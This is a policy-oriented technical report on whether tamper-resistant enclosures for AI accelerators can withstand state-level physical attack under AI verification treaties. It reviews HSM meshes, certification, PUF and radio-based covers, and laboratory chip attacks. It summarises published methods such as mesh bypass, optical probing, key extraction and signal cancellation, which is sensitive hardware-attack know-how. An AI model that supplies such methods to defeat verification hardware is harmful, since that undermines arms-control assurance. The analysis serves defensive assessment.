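# Tamper-Resistant Chip Enclosures Against State-Level Physical Attack: How Mature Is the Technology?

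## What tamper protection would have to do under an AI agreement

Tamper protection defends hardware against attackers who have physical access to it. Engineers have used secure enclosures for decades to guard the processors that hold cryptographic keys, and cheaper versions protect payment terminals and games consoles. A newer proposal would use these enclosures in arms control. The most capable AI models run on accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, and developers train these models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of such chips. If an accelerator could reliably report how it was used, one state could show a rival that it was keeping to an AI agreement without handing over its models, data or code. The state that owns the chips and claims to comply is called the Prover, and the party checking that claim is called the Verifier.

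In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for such agreements. Four include verification mechanisms built into the chip, but none relies on these alone, since all four also send inspectors to the site. Five of the eight include cameras that the comparison lists as tamper-proof. But in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge that on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method they examined, if the security problems are solved.

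### The owner as attacker

Chip security has mostly protected users from other people. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that monitoring compliance reverses this, because the chip's user may be the attacker. A bank that buys a hardware security module (HSM), a dedicated computer that keeps cryptographic keys inside a tamper-responding enclosure, also supplies the locked room, guards and auditors that protect it. Under an AI agreement, the Prover would supply these too, but it is also the party that might tamper with the chips.

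The Prover also has honest reasons to open the machines, since technicians routinely work on hardware in data halls. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

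The companies that sell secure accelerators did not design for this. NVIDIA, which designs most of the accelerators in use, offers a mode called confidential computing that keeps a customer's work hidden from the cloud company running the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) says this mode assumes an attacker who may control the host computer, listen on the wires between processor and accelerator, load other firmware and pull the accelerator out of its slot. Opening the package to probe the connections inside is out of scope, on the grounds that dense modern packaging makes this difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of AI models, likewise excludes attacks that splice devices into the memory connections or physically swap accelerators.

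The point about destroyed silicon applies well to a thief with one stolen card, but much less to a state with a hundred thousand. The state can ruin several hundred cards while its engineers develop an attack, log the losses as ordinary failures, and then use the attack on the rest.

### Where the keys and the monitor sit

AI hardware is built in layers, and an enclosure could go round any of them. The innermost layer is the die, the piece of silicon that computes. NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator has two dies, each about as large as a chip-printing machine can print in one exposure, and eight sites for high-bandwidth memory, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. In the preceding Blackwell generation, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, a board carries two accelerators and a general-purpose processor, a tray holds two boards, and a rack holds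 72 accelerators plus the switches that connect them. Each chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which any enclosure has to let out.

The most important secret is the Device Identity Key, a unique key that the factory burns into fuses on the die. Gu and colleagues conclude from NVIDIA's patents, and from traffic they intercepted on its H100 accelerator, that only one small security processor can read the key.

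Attestation, a signed statement from a device about its identity and the software it runs, builds on that key. As the accelerator starts, a chain of small processors checks the signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The chip combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key, the Attestation Key, and uses the identity key to certify it. When a remote party requests attestation, the chip returns 64 records, each containing a cryptographic fingerprint of firmware or configuration, and signs them with the Attestation Key. The remote party follows five certificates back to an NVIDIA root, asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them, and compares the fingerprints with approved values from NVIDIA. This assumes that only the chip has its key and that the circuits taking the fingerprints are the ones NVIDIA designed.

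Attestation of this kind covers the software loaded at launch, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. A separate mechanism has to monitor what the chip does afterwards. Petrie and Aarne propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in which a "guarantee processor" monitors the workload and certifies that it met agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware. They consider putting this processor on the die, in the memory stack, in the network card or on a plug-in module.

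The monitor's location determines how much the enclosure must cover. To interfere with logic on the die, an attacker would probably need something like a focused ion beam (FIB), an instrument that cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale. If the monitor is in a network card, the attacker can target the wiring instead. Blackwell systems encrypt the links between accelerators and between accelerator and host processor, which blocks some of these attacks. But code and data inside the package must be unencrypted while the accelerator processes them.

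### Stealing a key, altering the logic, swapping the device

The Prover could cheat by extracting an accelerator's identity key and using it to sign reports on any computer as though they came from that accelerator. The reports could describe whatever workload the Verifier hopes to see. Each key would let the Prover impersonate only one accelerator, so hiding a large training run would take thousands of keys.

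An attacker who alters or bypasses the monitoring logic can leave the key in the chip and still cause it to be used to sign false data. Petrie and Aarne give the example of resetting the counter that records how many operations a chip has performed. They also describe disturbing a chip's supply voltage while it checks a firmware signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept unauthorised code.

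The Prover may be able to replace the device without any microscopic work. It could install a look-alike that lacks the monitor, or keep the genuine accelerator powered in a side room to sign reports while a different accelerator does the computing.

Tamper resistance makes physical interference difficult, slow or expensive. It helps against extraction and alteration, because the attacker has to get through a physical barrier, but does little against substitution, because the attacker can replace the device without opening the original.

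Tamper evidence ensures that interference leaves a trace that a later inspection can find. It works best against altered logic, because a modified accelerator is useful only while it stays in service, where an inspector may select it. Stolen keys are harder to deal with, because a copied key keeps working after the damaged chip is thrown away. The Verifier therefore has to account for every missing unit and cancel its key. To reveal substitution, the trace must be in whatever attaches the device to its place, such as a seal that nobody can move intact to another machine.

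Tamper response detects interference as it happens and erases keys or disables the chip. It suits key extraction, where evidence found a month later comes too late. Erasure alone does not alert the Verifier, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent all-clear signal, with an investigation whenever one stops sending it. Some designs tie the key to the enclosure through a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variations yield a key that the device need not store. Damage to the enclosure then spoils the key. None of these measures prevents a swap unless the protected boundary includes the connections to the rest of the machine.

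O'Gara and colleagues reserve the word "tamper-proof" for measures that make tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker, so whether a measure qualifies depends on the attacker as well as the device. Petrie and Aarne think a state can probably compromise the best enclosures now available.

### What kind of adversary a state is

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties, and mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and in the logic that validates licences. Signed firmware and properly enforced start-up checks can in principle stop them. Well-resourced non-state groups can buy equipment to infer keys from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or to disrupt its checks with voltage glitches. They would use these attacks selectively.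 Nation states have semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories, where they can rewire a finished circuit with a focused ion beam (FIB), open packages and probe the wires inside, or reverse-engineer a whole design.

Ansari argues that such laboratory work does not scale to thousands of chips, but this claim needs a cost model to support it. Ansari considers supply chain compromise the greater danger, because one backdoor inserted at the design or foundry stage affects an entire production run. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which adapts US government security controls to AI, likewise warns that an attacker who can modify the chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection.

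The tiers are more useful than simply calling a chip secure or insecure. However, they sort attackers by resources, and attackers with fewer resources can reuse methods that others developed. An attack that took a national laboratory two years to devise may need only a trained technician and a lab bench once someone has written down the method.

Petrie and Aarne also distinguish adversaries by whether they are willing to be caught. In treaty verification, they treat the state as a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught, because a state willing to cheat openly could just stop cooperating. They suggest it might assign hundreds of specialists to the task. An overt adversary, for which they imagine thousands of experts, has decided to break the agreement publicly and wants its accelerators free of restrictions. Tamper evidence can deter a covert adversary but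 is useless against an overt one, so the device must disable itself before an overt attacker gets control. The same government can be both at different times. It may spend years secretly perfecting an attack on spare units and use it across the fleet only on the day it withdraws.

Besides staff, a state with a semiconductor industry already has much of the laboratory it would need for an attack. Chip manufacturers need failure-analysis instruments to find faults in their own products, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that the same methods let an attacker inspect and modify a working chip; electron microscopes and FIBs are also getting cheaper. The state may also have the design files, since a party to the agreement could demand a role in designing or making the protected hardware. Petrie and Aarne worry that it would use that role to steer the enclosure towards a design vulnerable to a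 particular kind of laser attack that only it knows about.

Tamper protection would also have to withstand insiders. Dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the modifications that let its cars cheat on emissions tests, and an intelligence service is better at secrecy than a car company. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Petrie and Aarne, estimates that a generation of accelerators remains useful for frontier development until 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. An attacker therefore has at least that long to work on silicon that its designers can no longer change.

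### Four tests of treaty-grade assurance

Treaty-grade assurance would mean that each side is confident enough in the device to rely on it to reveal significant cheating by the other in time to respond. No agreed standard translates this into an engineering requirement. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a technical body decides whether verification gives "sufficient assurance", but the draft sets no threshold for that decision. If the assurance is insufficient, the owner must power the chips off under continuous verification.

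Petrie and Aarne propose that a system is secure enough when circumventing it is not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, but it is a poor one because the treaty has no standing inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while party to it. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors aim to ensure that diversion of nuclear material leaves detectable evidence. This model is better suited to dealing with a covert adversary, but it does not settle how likely detection must be or how soon it must happen.

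States would also have to believe that the tamper protection works. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if states think the chance of subversion is high enough, this can undermine mutual verification even if nobody has subverted anything. States would then fall back on full visibility into every workload or on disconnecting the chips, and disconnection gives up the income from running existing models.

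In the absence of a standard, four tests can stand in for one.

**Cost per device.** Attacking *n* accelerators costs roughly *F* + *n* × *c*, where *F* is the cost of developing the method and *c* is the cost of applying it once, including the chips it ruins. Published attacks usually provide some information about *F*. A state planning a large secret training run cares mostly about *c*, which Petrie and Aarne concede is hard to estimate for the best enclosures.

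**Exposure to a class break.** In a class break, an attacker who defeats one device can defeat all others of its type without repeating the work, so *c* falls almost to nothing. A flaw in the monitoring firmware could allow this. So could theft of the key a manufacturer uses to certify new devices, since the thief could give any machine a valid identity. Petrie and Aarne describe a subtler case, in which tampering destroys the key that decrypts an accelerator's firmware and so leaves the accelerator useless. An attacker who obtains one unencrypted copy of that firmware, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, can restore every accelerator in the fleet.

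**The chance of detection** depends on what traces an attack leaves, how many devices inspectors examine, and whether they can tell tampering from wear and routine repair. Intelligence services and whistleblowers increase that chance. Even conclusive evidence is too late if it surfaces after the forbidden model is finished.

Each party must be able to check for itself that the protection works and hides no backdoor, without trusting whoever made it. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to scan a manufactured chip and check that its layout matches the published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest using open designs, scanning randomly chosen chips, and having processors from three manufacturers vote on each result.

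Current products are far from passing this last test. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct how NVIDIA's confidential computing works from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. When they scanned the control registers of an H100 in its protected mode, 1,042 fields still returned values to the untrusted host, and NVIDIA has not explained publicly what most of its registers do. The makers of the most highly certified HSM enclosures also disclose little about their tamper defences. Petrie and Aarne suggest this is probably because hardware security still relies on obscurity. A Verifier would have to insist on disclosure, but the same documents would also show the Prover's laboratory where to start an attack.

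## How tamper-responding enclosures are built and tested

HSM makers are so secretive that outsiders have learned much of what they know about tamper defences by taking products apart. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al., 2019) compares the insides of IBM and HP modules with the short security policies that vendors file for certification. The researchers, from the Fraunhofer security institute in Germany and DSO National Laboratories in Singapore, were developing a rival design, so their criticisms of the products may not be impartial.

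### From the resin to the key

IBM introduced its 4758 secure coprocessor, an HSM on a plug-in card, in the late 1990s. Its successors include the 4765, the 4767 and, since 2022, the 4770. In the models that outsiders have described, a conductive mesh surrounds the electronics, a circuit monitors the mesh, and a battery keeps that circuit running when the card has no other power.

An attacker first has to get through an opaque resin that resists cutting tools and solvents. The resin covers an envelope from the materials company W. L. Gore, a flexible plastic sheet with conductive tracks printed on four layers. Zigzag tracks on two of the layers cover the gaps between diagonal tracks on the other two. On the most sensitive layer, neighbouring tracks are at most 0.3 mm apart. The monitoring circuit continuously measures the tracks' electrical resistance, which changes if a drill cuts one.

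The materials are deliberately weak. When Immler and colleagues pulled an envelope apart, the tracks tore and stuck to the wrong layer. The track layout also differs from one device to the next and is hard to see in X-ray images, so an attacker has to work out where the tracks run on each new device, even after practising on others.

Other sensors cover attacks that leave the mesh intact. Light detectors inside the envelope respond if someone opens it, and the 4767 also monitors voltage and temperature, as Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) note in *Anti-Tamper Radio*. The 4758, whose design Sean Smith and Steve Weingart described in 1999, also had radiation sensors. The module's last defence is to erase its memory, but an attacker who froze or irradiated it first might still recover the keys. Extreme cold slows the fading of data in a memory chip that has lost power, and X-rays can imprint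 data on the chip. The module therefore erases its keys as soon as conditions leave the permitted range.

The keys are stored in volatile memory, which needs constant power to retain its contents. When a sensor trips, the response circuit wipes that memory. Immler and colleagues point out that the module needs an energy reserve inside the enclosure to finish the wipe, since an attacker may cut the power while breaking in. Erasing the keys may also do less than a treaty requires. O'Gara and colleagues observe that a device can delete information more easily than it can permanently disable itself, and an accelerator without its keys may still be able to train a model.

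The battery causes most of the practical trouble. The manufacturer arms the sensors at the factory, and the battery has to power them through shipping, storage and years of service. Heat or vibration in transit can set off a false alarm, so vendors typically send these modules by priority courier in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specified the 4765 to operate only between 10 and 35 °C. If the battery runs flat, the module loses its keys and nobody can vouch for it. A Prover could exploit this, because a module that erased its keys during a failed attack may look much like one whose battery ran flat in storage.

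HP's Atalla module used a much simpler enclosure. Two covers clamped onto the circuit board and pressed several electrical contacts closed, so prying the covers off opened the contacts. The mesh in the covers had tracks 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart. It formed a single loop, so HP could not vary the layout between devices. The module drew power from ten batteries, two on its carrier board and eight on an expansion card.

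### What Level 4 certifies

The IBM and HP modules both reached Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. The current version is FIPS 140-3. Accredited laboratories test modules, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a list of those that pass.

From Level 3 upwards, a module must respond to intrusion by erasing its keys, but the mechanism can be simple. Staat and colleagues cite the Level 3 HSM behind Amazon's key management service. The HSM's published description mentions a hard metal case, a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure. At Level 4, a protective envelope must completely surround the module and be very likely to detect penetration from any direction, with or without external power. Detection must trigger immediate erasure of all unprotected keys. A Level 4 module must also shut down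 or erase its keys if temperature or voltage leaves the normal range. Testers try to breach the envelope and take the module outside its normal temperature and voltage ranges to see whether it reacts.

The standard doesn't specify the smallest hole the envelope must detect or the attack budget it must withstand. HP obtained both a Level 3 and a Level 4 certificate for its module, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could find between the two versions was how they reacted to temperature. Level 4 therefore covers both a mesh with 0.3 mm spacing and one with 1 mm spacing.

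Rules for payment terminals are more specific, and imply that the mesh should catch a drill about 0.3 mm wide. But a hole is only the first step in an attack, and evaluators who use the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, score the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment needed to get all the way from a closed box to a usable secret. A product passes if this score, called the attack potential, is high enough. Immler and colleagues conclude from this that some attack will always be possible, and that certification measures how much effort it takes.

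In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the top rating, Level 4, all from IBM and a smaller company called Private Machines. NIST had scheduled certificates under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, to leave its active list in September 2026, so the number may have changed since.

Petrie and Aarne add that nobody has publicly broken these devices, but this is weak evidence because few attempts have been published. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues observe in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) that academic work on tamper detection is scarce compared with other hardware security, partly because companies keep their designs secret and some applications are sensitive. A failed attempt erases the target, so a researcher needs a supply of expensive modules to learn anything.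 Banks that own such modules have no reason to drill into them, and an intelligence service that found a way in would keep quiet about it. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher outside IBM, analysed the 4758 and judged its physical protection good, but the 4758 is a 1990s product, and the absence of later published breaks adds little to his verdict.

Petrie and Aarne also mention that someone broke an older IBM coprocessor, without saying how. The best-known published attack on the line came in 2001, when Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, also at Cambridge, extracted keys from a 4758 by sending its banking software legitimate commands in a combination the software's designers had not foreseen. The attack required an insider's permissions, less than half an hour with the machine, and a day or two of computing on a circuit board that cost about $1,000. Nobody touched the enclosure, so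 the sensors had nothing to detect. Until IBM corrected the software, the method would have worked on any 4758 running it, which makes it a class break. A guarantee processor that accepts commands from its owner would face the same danger, no matter how good its mesh was.

### Covers that generate their own key

Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, argue that a battery-backed circuit must draw very little power to run for years, but needs more to measure finely enough to detect subtle tampering. Immler and colleagues add that resistance is a crude quantity to monitor, because an attacker can in principle bypass a track with a substitute of equal resistance. They also argue that the specialised envelope risks making customers dependent on a single supplier they have to trust, and that the keys are safe only if the erasure circuit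 works at the moment of attack.

Their alternative uses a PUF, so there is no stored key to erase. The first version, B-TREPID, is an envelope made by a custom process. The 2019 version is a cover that an ordinary maker of flexible circuit boards can produce. It contains two crossed sets of 16 electrodes, with tracks 0.1 mm wide, between grounded shields. The electrodes form 256 tiny capacitors where they cross, and small manufacturing irregularities give each one a slightly different capacitance.

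When the device starts, a circuit under the cover checks for broken or shorted tracks. It then measures the capacitors in pairs, which cancels most of the variation that neighbouring capacitors share, and converts the 128 differences into a key. That key decrypts the firmware and secrets of the protected computer. While the computer runs, the circuit keeps measuring and raises an alarm if the values shift. Drilling through the cover while the power is off changes the capacitances, so the device cannot reconstruct its key at the next start.

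The team measured 115 covers and attacked several with a hobbyist's rotary tool. A hole 0.3 mm wide, the smallest in their attacker model, always cut at least one electrode in each direction and disturbed at least 23 of the 128 values. They estimate that each lost value adds about 3.46 bits to what an attacker must guess, so even an attacker who could read all the undamaged values would have to search roughly 2^80 combinations, which is impractical. Because of the electrode geometry, a 0.2 mm drill is also certain to break an electrode, but a 0.1 mm drill may miss.

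An attacker who repairs the severed electrodes has fewer values to guess. The team drilled a 5 mm hole and reconnected the electrodes with thin copper wire, doing part of the work before mounting the cover to make the task easier. This left 18 wrong values, or about 62 bits of guessing, which Immler and colleagues no longer consider out of reach. Repairing a 0.3 mm hole left only eight wrong values. By the same arithmetic, that is about 28 bits, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. In both cases, a separate measurement of each capacitor's absolute value still exposed the damage. Security after a careful repair therefore depends on that check, which gives the attacker a reason to target the chip that performs it.

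False alarms are a problem for PUFs too, because capacitance drifts with temperature and the device has to correct the resulting errors. The team tested three covers between −20 and +60 °C and found that temperature typically upset fewer than three to five values. An unrepaired hole upsets at least 23, but the repaired 0.3 mm hole upset only eight, which leaves little margin. Immler and colleagues recognise that an attacker would work at the temperature at which the factory first recorded the key, so that the error correction has capacity to spare for the damage. Three covers are too few to show how often false alarms would occur in a fleet of a hundred thousand accelerators.

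The tests also left out much of what a state could do. The team aimed for protection comparable to Level 3, one level below IBM's modules, and assumed that attackers would try to penetrate the cover with holes of at least 0.3 mm. It lacked the laser equipment to patch one cover with a piece cut from another, and had no expertise in chemical solvents. X-ray scans in two and three dimensions revealed nothing about the key, but the team used only the scanner it had. It judged removing the cover intact to be impractical, and did not test a finished, resin-filled assembly.

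Petrie and Aarne raise two further difficulties. Generating a key from a PUF may take seconds, so the enclosure still needs active sensors that react within milliseconds. The key must also pass through wires and registers on the chip while the device uses it, and an attacker with microscopic probes might read it there. PUFs inside the silicon face similar attacks and do not protect the circuit board around them.

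For a treaty, the strongest argument for this approach is that the parties can inspect it. The secret is in the random variation of each cover, not in the design, so the parties could publish the layout, commission covers from factories they choose and let rival laboratories attack them. Immler and colleagues published their circuit, their statistics and the attacks that came closest to working, but they say a real product would keep some secrecy by adding obfuscation. The factory would also remain a weak point, because the device first generates its key there and a manufacturer working for the Prover could keep a copy.

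O'Gara and colleagues recommend exploring PUF enclosures for AI hardware, mainly to avoid battery complications. A later design, *FORTRESS*, combines an envelope with a built-in security sensor and addresses how to integrate the separate parts into a complete module.

### Listening for intruders by radio

A mesh has to cover every square centimetre of whatever it protects, and it cannot be resealed once opened. *Enclosure-PUF*, a talk at the 35th Chaos Communication Congress, proposed protecting whole computers with radio waves instead. Staat and colleagues built and tested such a system. One antenna inside a metal case transmits and another receives. The signal reflects off every surface inside, so the received pattern works as a fingerprint of the interior. If someone inserts a tool or moves a cable, the pattern differs from the reference recorded in a trusted setting.

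In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once a robot had pushed it 16 mm in. Detection was harder in a working server because fans turn and parts warm up. The team tested the server for ten days with a 1 mm needle at a depth of 40 mm, while the processors alternated between idle and full load. After the least stable 30% of frequencies were discarded, the system could nearly always distinguish the needle from normal operation, though the two sets of readings sometimes overlapped slightly.

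Those results apply only to the part of the server that the radio waves reached well. The long test used 117 of the 170 holes through which the robot could insert a needle. The system also detects very little close to the walls, where the field is weak. In this server, the underside of the main circuit board probably lies in such a zone, so an attacker could come from below undetected. More antennas would close some of these gaps. The system also needs a battery, because if it loses power, it cannot rule out tampering during the outage. It is also slow, since it averaged ten readings that each took about a quarter of a second.

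The 2021 design assumed that an attacker could not work out how an intrusion would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues doubt this, because a determined attacker could build a replica and measure the effect. A Prover would hardly need a replica, because it would own thousands of identical servers. Once it knew the effect, it could transmit a signal that cancels the change its tools cause.

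The proposed remedy is a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, which the monitor can switch individually between two states. Changing the pattern changes the fingerprint, and an attacker who does not know the current pattern cannot calculate the right cancelling signal. This was tested in a simulation that favored the attacker by letting them feed a signal straight into the receiver. Cancellation worked well when the attacker knew the pattern. When the pattern was secret and the monitor used a band 320 MHz wide, the system missed fewer than 10% of intrusions. Security then depends on the pattern staying secret, which is a more modest assumption than that nobody can copy a server.

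The same experiments produced the clearest published figures on false alarms. The team inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions in a desktop computer. With a band 7 GHz wide the system missed none, but radio regulations may not allow so wide a band. With 20 MHz at one frequency it missed 77%. A running fan then forced a choice between false alarms and missed needles, unless the team tuned the reflectors to suppress the fan's effect:

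| Reflectors | Alarm threshold set with | Fan | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | Fan off | Off | 0% | 23.8% |
| Random patterns | Fan off | On | 83.4% | 6.9% |
| Random patterns | Fan on | On | 0% | 77.0% |
| Tuned pattern | Fan off | On | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Tuned pattern | Fan on | On | 0% | 22.8% |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the team set each threshold just high enough to exclude every false alarm in the same data. A rate of 2.4% is far too high for a device that destroys its keys when it detects an intrusion. If the errors were independent, a monitor taking one reading a second would raise a false alarm about every 42 seconds. Requiring several suspicious readings in a row would help but would slow the response. A pattern tuned to ignore the fan is fixed, whereas the defence against cancellation requires patterns that change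 unpredictably. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues leave combining the two to future work.

Both radio studies used pre-drilled holes, kept the measuring equipment outside the case, and simulated intrusion only with metal needles. Staat and colleagues reason that anything larger than a needle would be easier to detect. This is plausible for metal tools but less clear for thin glass or plastic, which disturb radio waves less. An attacker could use a glass fibre to carry laser light.

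### Moving the mesh

*Can't Touch This* (Jan Götte and Björn Scheuermann, 2022) proposes spinning the mesh around the electronics at high speed. To drill through the mesh or bridge its tracks, an attacker would have to stop the rotor or move along with it, and a motion sensor on the rotor detects any change of speed, so the mesh can be much coarser than Gore's. Götte and Scheuermann made theirs from commercial circuit boards and monitored it with an accelerometer designed for cars. They argue that any university electronics laboratory could build such a module, which would suit parties that do not trust each other's suppliers.

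They built their prototype to show that the mechanism works and did not run drilling tests on it like those on the PUF covers, so there is no smallest detected hole or false-alarm rate to compare. Wear would be a particular concern in a data centre, because a rotor slowed by a failing bearing sets off the same alarm as one that an attacker is trying to stop.

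## Laboratory attacks on the chip itself

An attacker who gets past the enclosure can image the packaged chip's wires, measure its signals and rewire its circuits with the failure-analysis instruments that chip makers use on their own products. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial laboratories typically rent out such instruments for a few hundred dollars an hour.

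### Imaging a chip to recover its design

A chip is a slab of silicon with transistors on one face and a dozen or more layers of metal wiring on top. To recover a design, analysts have traditionally removed the layers one at a time, photographed each with an electron microscope, and used software to line up the pictures and trace the wires. The microscope can resolve details of a few nanometres but images only the surface, so analysts have to destroy the chip to photograph every layer.

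Imaging the whole area is also slow. In the mid-2010s IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the RAVEN programme (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics) to speed it up. The goal was to image every layer of one square centimetre of a 10 nm chip (a label that once gave the size of the smallest features and now mostly indicates the chip's generation) within 25 days. At that pace, imaging one of the two dies in a Rubin accelerator would take about seven months.

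X-rays pass through all the layers of a chip, so a computer can build a three-dimensional image from pictures taken at many angles. No lens focuses X-rays finely enough to show modern wiring, but Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes ptychography, a technique that needs no lens. The beam strikes the sample at many overlapping points, and an algorithm reconstructs the image from the scattered rays. The institute's physicists reached a resolution of 15 nm in 2017 and 4 nm in 2024. The 2024 sample was a piece of a commercial chip less than 5 micrometres across, cut out with a FIB. Collecting the data took 40 hours, though Fattaruso reports in *Physics Today* (2024) that a planned upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory cut this to one hour.

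A variant called laminography can image a flat chip without cutting out a sample. The institute used it on a 16 nm chip at 18.9 nm resolution. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers have since imaged AMD processors from the 7 nm generation.

All these experiments needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a large building. Laboratory instruments are much further behind. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes one that NIST built around an electron microscope. It imaged a block of about 1,200 cubic micrometres from a 130 nm chip, a generation from the early 2000s, in just over ten hours. The same job had taken 240 hours with the previous detector. The resolution was 75 to 80 nm, and the team thinks that under two hours of imaging would have given a comparable picture. Even at two hours a block, one instrument would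 need more than 60 years to image a square centimetre.

Commercial X-ray machines are coarser still, at 300 nm to 1 micrometre. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) includes a scan of an NVIDIA P100, an accelerator from 2016, in which a resolution of 0.7 micrometres was too coarse to separate the fine wiring layers inside the package. This is a bigger problem for a Verifier, who wants to check an accelerator without destroying it, than for a Prover, who can cut up spare chips and needs to understand only the small region that holds the security processor and the monitor. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) covers laser methods for finding such regions in an unfamiliar chip by mapping which areas switch at a known frequency, though a Prover who helped design the chip would not need to search for them.

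### Reading signals while the chip runs

In microprobing, the attacker rests a fine needle on a wire inside the chip and records its voltage. Oliver Kömmerling and Markus Kuhn described the method in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999), when pirates were already using it on pay-television cards. Attackers dissolved the plastic with acid, opened the chip's protective coating and probed the wires between memory and processor. This took hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory. A few needles were enough, because an attacker could repeat the same transaction and move the needles between runs.

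Makers of security chips responded by covering the circuits with a fine metal mesh and encrypting the memory. In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, an American chip security specialist, broke one such chip, from Infineon's SLE 66 family, which many personal computers used to protect keys. He got through the mesh with chemicals and a FIB, then tapped an internal connection that carried unencrypted data. The work took about six months. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, but that the skill required made it unlikely to affect many users. A state could easily spare a specialist for six months, although someone would still have to open each chip it wanted to attack.

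As chips gained more wiring layers, attackers turned to the back of the die, where only silicon covers the transistors. Helfmeier and colleagues, including Tarnovsky, published the first fully invasive attacks by this route in *Breaking and Entering through the Silicon* (2013). They used a needle to capture decrypted data from a processor's internal bus. They wrote that no chip then on the market had protection against entry from the back.

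Attackers can also use light to read signals inside a chip without physical contact. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about 1.1 micrometres, and the voltage on a transistor slightly changes how it reflects that light. An attacker with a laser scanning microscope can therefore observe transistors switching through the back of the chip. *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017), by Shahin Tajik and colleagues, describes this attack on a commercial 28 nm FPGA, a chip whose circuit the customer configures after manufacture. The configuration is stored in encrypted form outside the chip. The team recovered the decrypted configuration in less than ten working days, without inside knowledge of the design and without polishing the silicon.

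The laser spot in that experiment was about 1 micrometre wide, far larger than a 28 nm transistor. But an attacker only has to tell one stored bit from its neighbour, and the circuit that stores each bit contains many transistors. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) reports using an area of about 7 by 9 micrometres to read each bit on a 60 nm chip. It also notes that manufacturers increasingly mount chips face down, which leaves the back accessible. AI accelerators are mounted this way, with the cooler on the back.

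The technique still works on chips in service. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (September 2026) confirmed that Antonio Saavedra, an outside researcher, had read decrypted configuration data as it crossed an internal port on one of the company's 28 nm FPGAs. AMD considers such an attack outside the threat model for these chips, but suggests tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures for customers at higher risk.

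An attacker can read voltages at a finer scale with an electron beam than with light. Electrons escape more easily from a wire at low voltage than from one at high voltage, so the two differ in brightness under an electron microscope. The attacker has to put the chip in a vacuum and remove nearly everything that covers the wire, while keeping the circuit working.

### Masking and the limits of its proofs

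Masking keeps any single wire in a chip from carrying a secret. It splits each secret bit *x* into random shares, so that *x* = *x*₀ ⊕ *x*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *x*ₜ, where ⊕ gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Recovering the bit requires every share, and the chip draws new shares each time it uses the secret. Mathematicians have proved that with *t* + 1 shares, an attacker who can watch only *t* wires at a time learns nothing about the secret.

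The proofs therefore use the number of probes as a measure of an attack's difficulty. When Krachenfels and colleagues wrote, the most advanced commercial probing station had eight needles, so an attacker seemed unable to probe a design with nine shares. Masking also defeated ordinary optical probing, because that method has to average many repetitions of the same signal and the shares are different in every repetition.

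Krachenfels and colleagues, with Tajik among them, used a technique from failure analysis that removes the limit on probes. In laser logic state imaging, the attacker stops the chip's clock and adds a small ripple to the supply voltage. Transistors that are switched on show the ripple in the reflected light, and those that are switched off do not. One scan thus captures every stored bit in view, and needs no repetition. The team extracted complete 128-bit keys from masked circuits on the 60 nm FPGA. At a rental price of $300 an hour, including an operator, they estimated these costs:

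| Masked circuit | Location of the key registers | Scanning time | Rental cost |
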